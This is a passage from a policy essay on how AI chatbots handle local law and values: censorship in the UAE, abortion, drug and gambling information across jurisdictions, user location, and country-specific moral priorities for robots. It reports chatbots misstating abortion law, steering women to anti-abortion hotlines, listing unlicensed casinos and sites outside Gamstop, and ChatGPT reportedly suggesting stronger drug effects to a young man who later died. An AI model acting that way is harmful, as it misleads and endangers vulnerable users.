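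The test doesn't bind OpenAI directly, because the treaty applies to states, and the UAE has not ratified it. But under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect internationally recognized rights wherever they operate. When local law conflicts with those rights, companies should still look for ways to honor the rights' principles. Meta's Oversight Board applies the test's three conditions to Meta's decisions. OpenAI's February policy covers how the company will disclose a legal restriction but has no comparable test for deciding whether to accept one.

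### Withhold, omit, alter or leave

A company that faces such a ban has four main options. Suppose a user asks where gay couples can marry. More than 35 countries allow it.

| Option | What the user gets | What she is likely to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed withholding | A notice that local law prevents an answer | An answer exists, and she can look elsewhere |
| Silent omission | A survey of marriage laws that mentions only men marrying women | The survey is complete |
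| Altered facts | "No country allows it." | Something false |
| Leaving the market | No service | Nothing new on this or any other subject |

Altering facts is the worst option. A law can forbid a company to speak, but a company that lies goes further and uses its users' trust to mislead them. Silent omission can mislead users too, even when every sentence is true, as in the gentle reply about paracetamol. It also breaks OpenAI's own rule, because leaving out one side changes the balance of facts.

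Withholding information and saying so misleads the user least, but the wording of the notice matters. In Albergotti's example, the user is told that her *request* violates the law. That may be false, since a ban on promoting something doesn't necessarily forbid asking about it, and it could scare her out of asking again. The notice should say that the law restricts what the company may show her, name the law, and avoid implying that the company agrees with it.

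In 2012, Twitter introduced country-specific notices for withheld content and first used them when it hid a German neo-Nazi group's account in Germany only. In 2016, web engineers standardized error code 451 for pages that a site withholds for legal reasons. The standard recommends explaining who made the legal demand, which law it relies on, and which people and material it affects.

A government may forbid the notice as well. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) has a rule that could help in such a case. Whatever instructions Claude gets from the business that deploys it, it should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI promises that its own notices will give the reason, but it doesn't require the businesses and governments that build on its models to do the same. Anthropic's rule applies to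 more deployments, although Anthropic exempts some specialized models from the constitution. A chatbot for a ministry needs a rule that applies as widely as Anthropic's and also requires the notice to give the reason.

### Staying or leaving

The best argument for staying is that most requests have nothing to do with the forbidden subject. If OpenAI left a country over a ban on discussing gay rights, a nurse would lose help with drug doses and a student would lose help with algebra. Gay users would lose this help too, over a law that already harms them. They might turn to a competitor that omits things without telling them, whereas a notice at least makes the censorship visible.

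Google launched a censored search engine in China in 2006 and told users when it had removed results. In 2010, after hackers had attacked it and tried to read human rights activists' email, it stopped censoring and redirected users to its site in Hong Kong. It had held roughly a third of the Chinese search market, most of which it then lost to Baidu, a Chinese company that censored its results. Neither the notices nor Google's departure loosened the censorship. The Chinese government has more power to shut out foreign companies than most governments do, so a departure might achieve more elsewhere.

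The first argument for leaving is that the company itself takes part in the wrong, because someone has to build and test the filter. Once the filter exists, a government can easily add more subjects. Users may also start to ignore the notices, as they do cookie banners. And a company with money at stake is a poor judge of whether its presence does more good than harm. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in 2025, and Albergotti reported that Altman was seeking a further $50 billion, for which UAE capital might again be crucial.

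Leaving may also be easier for users than it once was. Albergotti points out that some open models are now small enough to run on a phone, where governments have trouble controlling them. These models are less capable than the leading systems, though, and people need some skill to find and install them.

It therefore seems defensible for a company to keep offering a consumer product in the country if it discloses every restriction, reads the law as narrowly as it honestly can, and challenges the law where courts will consider the challenge. It should leave if the government requires it to lie to users, identify them for punishment, or withhold information they need to stay safe. In these cases, the company also can't make up for the harm by being useful in other ways.

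OpenAI may have to obey Emirati law to offer ChatGPT in the UAE, but a law against certain speech doesn't require it to build the government a custom chatbot that favors the monarchy. If the UAE asked for one, OpenAI could decline the contract and keep offering the ordinary version. The government might retaliate, but OpenAI couldn't justify accepting the contract as legal compliance.

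## Information on abortion, drugs and gambling

A ban on an act isn't always a ban on talking about it, so a company that follows local law still has to work out what the law forbids. This is especially hard with abortion, drugs and gambling, whose legality can vary between countries and even within one.

An assistant should separate four questions:

1. Is the act legal where the user is?
2. Is it legal to give her information about it?
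3. Is it legal to help her arrange it?
4. Which safety facts are true wherever she is?

In Poland, a woman who ends her own pregnancy commits no crime, and women's groups openly publish advice on abortion pills. But anyone who supplies her with the pills risks up to three years in prison. A chatbot in Warsaw can therefore explain how the pills work, but a shopping agent shouldn't order them without legal advice.

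### Information and assistance in court

In February 1971, a weekly newspaper in Virginia ran an advertisement for a New York organization that arranged clinic abortions for women. The advertisement stated that abortion was legal in New York and that patients didn't have to live there. At the time, Virginia banned most abortions and made it an offense to encourage one in print. A court fined the editor, Jeffrey Bigelow, $500.

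In *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Bigelow's conviction over the advertisement. Virginia couldn't regulate New York's clinics, stop its residents from going to them, or prosecute those who went. The Court concluded that Virginia also couldn't bar people from publishing information about an activity that was legal in New York. Virginia's supreme court had called the advertisement an offer of a service rather than a statement of fact. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it also informed people who were curious about New York's law or wanted to reform Virginia's.

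*Bigelow* is less secure than it was because it relied partly on *Roe v. Wade*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. In 1993, the Court also let the federal government stop a North Carolina radio station from advertising Virginia's lottery, although the lottery was legal in Virginia, where over 90% of the station's listeners lived. *Bigelow* is therefore better support for an assistant that explains another state's law than for one that carries paid advertisements.

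In *Open Door and Dublin Well Woman v. Ireland* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights considered a ban on giving information about abortion clinics abroad. Ireland prohibited abortion, but Irish women committed no crime by traveling to Britain for one. An Irish court had permanently forbidden two counseling organizations to help pregnant women find clinics abroad. The organizations challenged only the ban on giving information, not the bans on booking travel and referring women to clinics.

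The judges accepted that Ireland could act to protect its people's moral beliefs about unborn life, but found that this ban went too far. It covered every pregnant woman, whatever her age, health or reasons. The counselors explained the options without recommending abortion, and women could find the same addresses in British magazines and London telephone directories. More than 3,500 Irish women a year were still having abortions in Britain. The evidence suggested that some were now having them later in pregnancy and missing medical checks afterward. Women with little education may have suffered most, because they were less able to find the information elsewhere.

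Eight of the 23 judges disagreed. One dissent, available on Lexploria, cites the Irish chief justice's view that the counselors were assisting in the destruction of unborn life. This objection has some force, since giving a clinic's address helps a woman who has already decided to have an abortion. But Ireland let women travel abroad for abortions, so it is hard to see why the state should stop them from learning where to go.

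Ireland later wrote the distinction into law. Under a 1995 act, a doctor could give a patient the number of an English clinic but could not make the appointment. A chatbot that lists clinics differs in the same way from an agent that books an appointment. American courts also separate speech from practical help. In 2023, Idaho made it a crime to help a minor get an abortion without her parents' knowledge by "recruiting, harboring, or transporting" her. A federal appeals court blocked the ban on recruiting in 2024 because it could cover encouragement and advice, but let Idaho enforce the rest.

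In Germany, a woman could have an abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy after counseling, but the doctors who performed abortions could not publicly explain the methods and risks. The German Federal Government's *Cabinet approves repeal of Section 219a* gives the penalty as a fine or up to two years in prison. Parliament voted in June 2022 to repeal the ban, which dated from 1933, according to Euronews' *German lawmakers vote to end Nazi-era ban on ‘advertising’ abortions* (2022). Misleading or distasteful advertising remains illegal. So an assistant can't assume that information about an act is legal because the act is.

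### Abortion

Abortion laws differ in whom they punish as well as in what they allow. In England and Wales, a law that took effect at the end of April 2026 protects women from criminal investigation for having an abortion, according to The Fuller Project's *Abortion is becoming a new front in Reform UK's culture war*. Doctors still have to follow the older rules.

| Place | The woman herself | People who help her |
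|---|---|---|
| Texas | No penalty, although nearly all abortions are illegal | Prison for doctors; lawsuits for at least $100,000 against suppliers of pills |
| New York | Legal to 24 weeks, and later in some cases | The state shields doctors who prescribe to patients elsewhere |
| England and Wales | No criminal investigation | Doctors may usually act up to 24 weeks |
| Poland | No penalty | Up to three years in prison |
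| Malta | Up to three years in prison | Up to four years for doctors |

The Texas lawsuits are brought under HB 7, which since December 2025 has let private citizens sue people who make, mail or provide abortion pills for use in the state. New York's shield law protects some of those people, so the two states' laws can conflict over the same shipment. Louisiana has classed both abortion drugs as controlled substances since 2024. A 2023 Texas bill would have made internet providers block websites that help women get pills, but it didn't pass.

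Reading the statutes isn't always enough to learn the law. Autonomy News reports that Nevada has codified abortion rights but that a ban from 1911 remains on its books.

Chatbots have often got abortion law wrong. In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash six questions about each of Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, asking each question three times. Of the 108 long answers, 34% were false or misleading and 45% left out relevant details. The models made the most errors about New Jersey, which has the fewest restrictions of the three. GPT-4o invented a 24-hour waiting period there, perhaps because so much writing about American abortion law concerns restrictions. Both models are now old, and the scoring was strict, counting an answer as incomplete if it omitted any relevant statute.

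Advocates have reported similar problems. When If/When/How, an abortion-rights group, asked ChatGPT how to get an abortion in Texas, ChatGPT directed it to a crisis pregnancy center, which tries to dissuade women from abortion. When asked about a state with a ban, Gemini didn't mention that doctors in states with shield laws mail pills there. Mashable reports that for a period ChatGPT gave Texans no clear answer about getting pills by mail. These are isolated examples, but the women who ask such questions may have only a few weeks to act.

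An AI should give the same medical facts in every state. A medication abortion uses two drugs, mifepristone and then misoprostol. Some anti-abortion groups promote the hormone progesterone as a way to "reverse" mifepristone. In August 2025, the watchdog Campaign for Accountability asked five AI services two questions each about changing one's mind after taking mifepristone (*AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”*, 2025). Seven of the ten answers gave the number of a hotline run by an anti-abortion organization, and five of those gave no other number. Only one answer mentioned that many pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone.

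A 2023 review of mostly poor evidence found that taking progesterone to reverse a medication abortion did not significantly increase the share of pregnancies that continued. Researchers stopped a trial of the treatment in 2019 after three women hemorrhaged. Two of them had received a placebo, so the danger may come from skipping the second abortion drug, though Campaign for Accountability treats the hemorrhages as evidence that reversal is unsafe. Nine states require doctors to tell patients about reversal, but the evidence is the same in every state, so these laws give a chatbot no reason to present the treatment as proven.

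Both sides of the abortion debate also object to the organizations that chatbots recommend. la diaria's *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación* describes an investigation in which reporters posed as women and girls in Italy, Germany and Britain. All four chatbots, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3, presented as a legitimate source at least one group that discourages abortion. After an investigation for a German news site, Chernobylskaya (2026) warns in *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* that chatbots' apparent neutrality on abortion, especially ChatGPT's, can be deceptive. Conservatives at MRC Free Speech America (2025) complained that three of four chatbots, when asked what a crisis pregnancy center is, recommended or cited Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions.

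An assistant can meet both complaints without taking a side on abortion by saying who runs each service and whether it provides abortions, refers women to a provider, or tries to talk them out of having one. A woman who wants to continue her pregnancy needs to know this as much as one who doesn't.

The reports about minors also conflict. KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* (2026) summarizes leaked rules that bar Meta's chatbot from giving minors information that helps them get an abortion, although Meta disputes the claims. The National Pulse's *AI Is Helping Children Have Illegal Abortions Behind Their Parents’ Backs*, a partisan account, claims that ChatGPT told a user, supposedly 14 and in Tennessee, how to receive pills discreetly. If that is true, ChatGPT was helping to arrange the abortion as well as giving information. A company can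 forbid its chatbot to help arrange abortions and still let it tell a pregnant 14-year-old what the law is, which symptoms are dangerous, and whom she can call if someone at home is abusing her.

### Drugs

Cannabis laws also vary by place. A Canadian adult may buy cannabis in a licensed shop and carry up to 30 grams. A German adult may carry up to 25 grams and grow three plants, but ordinary shops can't sell cannabis. Dutch coffee shops sell it openly because the government tolerates the sales, though they are still an offense. Adults may buy cannabis in both New York and Ontario, but taking it across the border between them is a crime.

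These rules can change faster than a model's training data is updated. Thailand removed cannabis from its list of narcotics in 2022, and shops opened across the country. Since June 2025, buyers have needed a prescription. An assistant that relied on text from 2023 could get a tourist into trouble.

Singapore applies its drug laws to its citizens and permanent residents even when they are abroad. If a Singaporean student smokes cannabis legally in Toronto, Singapore can prosecute her when she returns, with a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. An assistant therefore can't determine which laws matter to her from her location alone. Singapore also punishes some kinds of instruction in drug use, so a company there needs legal advice about providing information as well as about sales.

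The most disputed kind of drug information is harm-reduction advice, which aims to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. Good evidence supports some of it. Programs in Massachusetts taught people to recognize an opioid overdose and gave them naloxone, which can reverse one. Walley and colleagues (2013) found that overdose death rates were 27% lower in communities with modest enrollment than in those with none, and 46% lower where enrollment was highest. But the programs combined training with naloxone, so the study doesn't show what advice alone would do.

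Critics worry that making drug use safer encourages it. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) found that American laws widening access to naloxone increased opioid-related emergency visits and, on average, did not reduce deaths. Rees and colleagues (2019) found that such laws did reduce deaths. Even if safety measures encourage some drug use, it doesn't follow that an assistant should withhold a warning from someone who is about to take a dangerous combination.

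A stronger objection is that chatbots may not stick to warnings. SFGate reported in January 2026 that Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian, had died of an overdose after seeking drug advice from ChatGPT for about 18 months. According to the report, ChatGPT refused at first but later suggested ways to get stronger effects. Such suggestions aren't harm reduction, and an assistant can refuse to make them while still telling anyone, anywhere, that taking alcohol, opioids and some anxiety drugs together can stop a person's breathing.

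### Gambling

Whether gambling is legal often depends mainly on who holds a license. A British adult may play roulette online, but a casino needs a license from the Gambling Commission to serve her, even if it operates from abroad. In the United States, an online casino licensed in New Jersey can't take bets from someone across the river in Manhattan.

India's Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act 2025 bans online games played for money, whether they depend on luck or skill. People who offer these games or process payments for them risk up to three years in prison, and people who advertise them risk up to two. The Act doesn't punish players, so a user in Mumbai who asks an agent to put 500 rupees into a rummy app commits no offense under it, but the company that runs the agent might commit one.

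Many countries also let people ban themselves from gambling. In Britain, people can use Gamstop to block themselves from every licensed gambling site for six months, a year or five years. Germany's Oasis scheme works similarly. Sites without a local license don't have to take part, so someone who wants to break their ban will look for those.

*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes two weeks of tests on seven chatbots in ten European countries. Three-quarters of the replies recommended sites with no European license. When reporters asked for the top ten casinos "not on Gamstop", the UK's self-exclusion scheme for gamblers, all seven chatbots named sites that might let users avoid the scheme. Claude was the least likely to name unlicensed operators.

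Many of the prompts asked for such sites, so the three-quarters figure doesn't show what an ordinary gambler would see. But when reporters in Greece asked only for casinos with good bonuses and fast payouts, ChatGPT listed ten, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behavior and offered lawful alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with that list.

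The head of a Portuguese AI research center blamed the many promotional pages that illegal gambling operators publish, which end up in models' training data. Campaign for Accountability explains the answers about abortion reversal in much the same way. For gambling, a simple remedy is for developers to have the assistant check the regulator's list of licensed operators in the user's country before it names a casino.

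The reason to respect a gambler's self-exclusion is the same in every country, even though gambling licenses differ. A woman who registered with Gamstop in Leeds has asked casinos to turn her away when she feels tempted. Gamstop doesn't cover Spanish casinos, but if she mentions her registration to an AI assistant during a week in Málaga, the assistant has the same reason not to help her find a casino there.

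### Five questions

The table applies the four distinctions to five users. The legal entries are simplified.

| User and question | Is the act legal? | Is information legal? | Is arranging it legal? | What is true everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston: "How can I get abortion pills?" | Mostly not, but the law doesn't punish her | Very probably | Supplying pills invites a lawsuit | How the drugs work, when they are unsuitable, and which symptoms need a doctor |
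| Malta: "I took the pills and I've soaked two pads an hour for two hours." | No | Yes | Calling an ambulance is legal | She needs emergency care now |
| Singaporean, 20, in Toronto: "Can I try cannabis?" | Yes in Ontario, but Singapore can punish her | Yes | Yes, from a licensed shop | Edibles can take hours to work, and she shouldn't drive |
| Lisbon: "Can I take MDMA with my antidepressant?" | No, but a small amount for personal use isn't a crime | Yes | Buying MDMA isn't, but using a drug-checking service is | With some antidepressants, MDMA can kill |
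| Leeds: "Which casinos aren't on Gamstop?" | She commits no crime by playing | Explaining is, but promoting unlicensed sites may not be | An agent shouldn't place the bet | Unlicensed sites may not pay out, and gambling to recover losses usually adds to them |

Legal status, the names of providers and what an agent may buy can vary by place. For example, the assistant can order cannabis for an adult in Toronto but not for one in Bangkok who has no prescription. It should give both the same warning about edibles. Emergency advice varies only in details such as the number to call.

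The woman in Malta may hesitate to go to a hospital because she fears the police. The assistant should first tell her to get help, because her legal risk, though real, doesn't make the bleeding less dangerous. It can also say that doctors generally treat such bleeding as they would after a miscarriage, and explain the legal risk if she asks.

The Houston question is the hardest for a company. The assistant gives the user facts about the law in several states when it explains that doctors in other states mail pills and that Texas lets people sue those doctors. Ordering the pills for the user is much closer to what HB 7 targets. If the company won't let its agent do that, the assistant should tell the user and still answer the question.

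### Finding out where the user is

All this assumes that the assistant knows where the user is, but a network address often gives the wrong location. A phone on a roaming plan usually connects through its home network, so a Singaporean in Toronto may appear to be in Singapore. A VPN, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, can make a user in Idaho appear to be in Sweden. Even the correct location may not be enough for people near a border. Abortion is illegal in Moscow, Idaho, but legal in Pullman, Washington, about eight miles away, so a woman in Moscow needs to know both states' laws.

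People conceal their location for good and bad reasons, such as hiding from a violent husband or getting around a casino's age check. An assistant that only gives information doesn't need to know the reason. An agent that buys something does need a reliable location, but licensed casinos and cannabis shops already check their customers' age and location. The agent can leave those checks to the businesses and refuse to help anyone get around them.

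Asking is usually the safest way to learn a user's location, but her answer creates a record. A log that connects her name, Texas and abortion pills could help someone bring a lawsuit, even though HB 7 doesn't let anyone sue her. In 2022, police in Nebraska used a warrant to get Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and both later went to jail. A company's promise to delete chats may not protect the user, because a court can order the company to keep them. For several months in 2025, a court in a copyright case made OpenAI keep conversations that users had deleted.

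An assistant should ask for no more detail about a user's location than it needs. The state is enough to explain abortion law, and a street address helps only if the user needs to find a clinic. The assistant should use the location only to answer the question and not store it in long-term memory. It can also describe the law in several places so that the user doesn't have to say where they are.

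### The strictest rule or a local guess?

A company could avoid guessing by applying the strictest rule everywhere, following Malta on abortion, Singapore on drugs and India on gambling. It would face little legal risk, and nobody would get an answer too permissive for their country.

But if an AI applied the strictest rule everywhere, most users would lose lawful help. A woman in London couldn't find out where to get an abortion, and a Canadian couldn't find out how strong a legal cannabis edible is. Refusing doesn't reliably prevent harm either. Thousands of women still traveled to Britain for abortions under the Irish ban, some of them later in pregnancy. Sometimes there is no strictest rule to apply, because laws conflict. Several US states require doctors to mention abortion reversal, while Colorado passed a law in 2023 that treated offering it as unprofessional conduct.

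An assistant can also do serious harm by guessing a user's location wrong. If it assumes a woman in Idaho lives in Washington, it may tell her that a friend can legally give her abortion pills. If it makes the opposite mistake, a woman in Washington may think she has no options. Wrong guesses are also risky with drug laws, since tourists have gone to prison over drugs that were legal at home.

Most of the harm from misjudging a user's location comes from guesses the user can't see. Suppose 1,000 users appear to be in Washington, but 50 are really in Idaho. If the assistant assumes they are all in Washington without saying so, it gives those 50 the wrong law. Applying Idaho's stricter law to everyone would deny the other 950 lawful help. Beginning with "In Washington" and adding that Idaho bans nearly all abortions lets the 50 notice the mistake while still helping the other 950.

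That works for information but not for purchases, because a user can ignore a paragraph about the wrong state more easily than she can undo an illegal order. An agent that isn't sure where she is should confirm her location before buying anything, and shouldn't buy if it still can't tell. It should never delay emergency advice to find out.

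## Moral priorities set by country

Laws and manners can give an AI system good reasons to act differently in another country. Letting the country determine whom the system saves or helps first is a much bigger step. Researchers already have data, mostly from an online game about car crashes, that a company could use for such a policy.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that showed visitors dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. In one, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred in each of thirteen dilemmas per session. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people in each group, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and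 whether they were crossing legally. The site opened in June 2016 and collected 39.6 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

The researchers measured each preference by subtracting the chance that visitors spared one kind of person from the chance that they spared the other. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points, so visitors choosing between young and old spared the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred to save people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

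The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one.

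Countries in the same cluster can differ widely. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* points out that Japan ranked first for sparing pedestrians over passengers and China 116th, although both are in the Eastern cluster. But all 130 countries favored the young, the higher-status and the larger group, differing only in how strongly.

Two of the study's correlations raise a concern about having machines follow these preferences. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favored high-status people more, and visitors from countries where women have worse health and survival prospects had a weaker preference for sparing women. A machine that copied local preferences would protect poor people and women least in the countries where they are already worst off. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences,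 which would explain the pattern but not justify it.

### Germany's rule against choosing by age

A year before the study appeared, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) rejected one of the study's strongest preferences as a rule for cars. The transport minister appointed the commission, and a former constitutional judge led it. In an unavoidable accident, its ninth rule bars software from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be acceptable. Another rule puts human life above animal life.

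The reason for the rule also covers social status, which the list doesn't mention. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, commission member Christoph Lütge was asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He answered that human dignity is inviolable, so a car shouldn't decide by people's characteristics. In 2021, the German parliament wrote a similar ban into the Road Traffic Act. Lütge's reason applies to people everywhere, including in countries the act doesn't cover.

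Awad and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and don't claim that their data should settle it. They warn that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. The government should therefore prepare an explanation, but the prospect of a backlash is a poor reason to give up the rule. They also caution that participants chose to take part, so policymakers shouldn't treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society prefers. A country's profile could be based on as few as 101 people. In the manuscript version of the paper, Awad and colleagues hope the experiment will encourage governments to hold inclusive public consultations.

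The format of the game may also have produced some of the preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, let participants say that a car should treat the two kinds of people equally, and most chose that. A visitor to the Moral Machine who believed in equal treatment could express this only indirectly, such as by always letting the car stay on course. But endorsing equality in the abstract is easy, and some people who do so might still click to save the baby. The same population can seem to favor either equality or the young, depending on the question.

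### Whom should a robot help first?

Ng and Kasneci adapted the dilemmas for robots in places such as hospitals, classrooms and hotels. In one scenario, a therapy robot has time for one session and must choose between a CEO and a homeless patient, either of whom could lose mobility by waiting. In another, a companion robot can comfort either a distressed child or a distressed grandparent. The person not chosen has to wait for help or go without it, but nobody dies.

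Ng and Kasneci gave nine scenarios, three each about group size, age and status, to four models that are now old: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They used English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four styles of prompt and 100 repetitions of each combination, this produced 57,600 decisions.

They used the Moral Machine results as a benchmark:

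| Preference for | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger group | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The younger person | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| The higher-status person | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference among the 117 ranked to 1 for the country with the strongest, so a country that scores 0 can still have a clear preference. Japan scored 0.00, but Japanese visitors spared the larger group about 69% of the time, 37 percentage points more often than the smaller group.

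The audit tested whether each model's choices put the four countries in the same order as the benchmark. For example, a model might help the younger person first in 90% of runs for Mexico, 80% for the United States, 60% for China and 50% for Japan. If it matches the benchmark on five of the six country pairs and reverses China and Japan, its concordance is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A model that reversed every pair would score −1.

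Across all the tests, the concordance was only 0.09. Mistral Large scored 0.32, and the other three models scored between −0.05 and 0.07. Asking the models to reason step by step, without examples of local tendencies, made the result worse. In nearly half of the results on group size, a model made the same choices for all four countries.

But a low score isn't necessarily a fault. If a robot in every country chose between the CEO and the homeless patient by referral date, it would treat both fairly and score zero. To score 1 on status, it would have to favor the CEO most often in Mexico and least often in Japan. Ng and Kasneci say that their benchmark describes tendencies and doesn't prescribe what robots should do, and they allow for universal limits based on rights. But they only call a result "calibrated", their best category, if the model chooses the larger, younger or higher-status side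 at least half the time.

The other findings are disturbing whatever one thinks of the benchmark. On the English status dilemmas, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person in 3% of runs on average, and Gemini in 90%. GPT-4o chose the homeless patient every time in 9 of 16 sets of runs about therapy, but chose a celebrity over an ordinary traveler every time in 14 of 16 sets about rebooking tickets. A hospital that buys a different model could therefore change which patients get help first without anyone there deciding to.

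The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because each combination of setting and dilemma had only one scenario, and the prompts always listed the larger, younger or higher-status side first. A general tendency to pick the first option can't explain why DeepSeek almost always picked the second, but the order may have affected other results.

### Verdicts that change with the language

Ng and Kasneci changed the language and the country together, so their audit can't show which one made a difference. Li and colleagues, who found that a model reversed its verdict on the paternity test in Chinese, changed only the language. They also tested models on 1,048 dilemmas of Chinese origin. All 13 models judged the people in these stories less harshly than the human annotators had, and most were even more lenient in Chinese, which moved them further from the Chinese benchmark. The benchmark is rough,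 because the researchers converted multiple-choice answers into verdicts on a narrator.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models gave different moral answers in different languages, but that their English answers generally matched human judgments best, even when the human judgments came from Chinese sources. If a model's Chinese answers expressed Chinese values, they should have matched Chinese judgments better than its English answers did. At least some of the variation is therefore probably error, as it is when models misjudge which societies are stricter about manners.

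Missing details seem to be one source of the differences between languages. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* found such differences in models' answers to ambiguous stories. When the stories stated outright what their institutions were like, the differences shrank to about the size found in stories with no institutional content. The models may therefore be filling in missing details differently in each language. Differences in how well countries' institutions work don't fully explain this, since the Hindi answers were the most lenient even though another country in the sample had a worse corruption score.

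A developer can reduce the problem by having the assistant ask about missing facts before it judges anyone. The developer should also test the assistant on the same dilemmas in several languages. If a verdict still changes with the language, the assistant should explain the considerations on each side instead of presenting one verdict as settled.

### Is priority by status a convention?

A defender of local variation might say that giving priority to high-status people is just a convention in some societies, like writing the family name first.

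But a convention has to be arbitrary, and priority by status isn't. It makes the same people wait every time. A homeless patient would do much better under a rule that considered her injury or when she arrived. The robot delivers the same number of therapy sessions under either rule, but that doesn't help a patient who loses her mobility while a CEO recovers.

It also fails the other test for a convention, which is whether the reason for a rule disappears when others stop following it. The patient's claim to treatment is based on her injury, so she would still have that claim if every other hospital treated executives first. The reasons someone might give for favoring the CEO don't depend on a shared practice either. If his company's workers needed him back, they would need him whatever other hospitals did.

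Some customs about rank and age pass the tests. A robot in Seoul can serve tea to the oldest guest first, because the order shows respect and the younger guests lose nothing that matters. It can't use the same custom to decide who gets oxygen. A moralized convention must also be compatible with everyone's equal worth, which excludes any rule that a poor person's recovery matters less.

Priority by age has better moral arguments behind it, but it isn't a convention either, because its supporters and critics both appeal to more than local habit. Some philosophers think fairness favors saving a child over a 75-year-old because the child has had less of her life. Others answer that the older patient values the rest of her life too and that a hospital shouldn't rank people by age.

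### The case for choosing locally

The best argument for local variation starts from this kind of disagreement. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it must have a rule for choosing between them, and several rules may be reasonable. If each doctor followed their own theory of fairness, a patient's chances would depend on who was on duty. A community can choose its own rule, much as a legislature chooses one of several acceptable ages at which people can consent to data collection.

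New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines rank patients mainly by their chance of survival, and let hospitals favor children when chances are equal. A 2022 German law on scarce intensive care also relied on the chance of survival, but forbade doctors to consider age as such. This difference doesn't show that either community acted wrongly, and neither rule lets doctors put an executive ahead of a homeless patient because of social status.

 

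Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a physician, proposed conditions for making such choices fairly. A body that rations care should publish its decisions and the reasons for them, and the people affected should be able to accept those reasons as relevant. It should also let people appeal, revise the rule when they raise good arguments, and make sure that someone enforces these conditions. Under the relevance condition, even a large majority couldn't fairly adopt priority by status, because homeless patients could reasonably reject it.

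Because the German law went through a public procedure, both patients and doctors could read the rule, criticize the reasons for it and take it to court. Nine people with disabilities complained to the constitutional court that doctors might pass them over, and in 2021 the court told parliament to protect them. Parliament debated and passed the law the next year. Doctors then challenged it, and in 2025 the court struck it down because the federal parliament lacked the power to make it.

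Nobody can do this with an average that a company inferred from a survey. Visitors to the Moral Machine gave no reasons for their choices, and they were deciding about cars, not setting priorities for a hospital. Ng and Kasneci admit they can't verify whether the preferences carry over to robots. People who need a care robot are also probably underrepresented among visitors to an online game. Survey opinion is weak evidence that a norm is even a convention, and even weaker evidence that a hospital may put some patients last.

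A robot's maker should therefore have the robot follow the hospital's published rule, as long as the rule respects patients' equal worth. If there is no such rule, the robot should call a nurse instead of ranking the patients itself.

### What a 60–40 split hides

Even an accurate survey can misrepresent many of the people it covers. Suppose 60% of people in a country think a robot should comfort a distressed child before a distressed grandparent, and 40% think the reverse. Measured as in the Moral Machine, the country's preference for the young is 60 − 40, or 20 percentage points. The score would be the same if everyone were torn and would choose the child six times in ten, so it doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are individually undecided.

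In the divided country, a robot that follows the majority helps the child every time, even though only 60% of people favor this. The robot could instead choose at random, with a 60% chance of helping the child. This would match the average opinion, but nobody in that country thinks chance should decide.

The 40% may also live close together. If most of them belong to an ethnic minority, a care home in their region might have 90 residents who want the grandparent helped first and 10 who want the child helped first. A robot meant to respect local culture would act against the wishes of 90% of these residents if it applied the national preference.

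A neighboring country might have the opposite split, with 40% favoring the child and 60% the grandparent. A robot that follows each country's majority would reverse its priorities at the border, even though knowing whether two people are compatriots barely helps to predict whether they agree. Two people picked at random from the same country agree with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. If one comes from each country, the probability is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%.

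### Visitors

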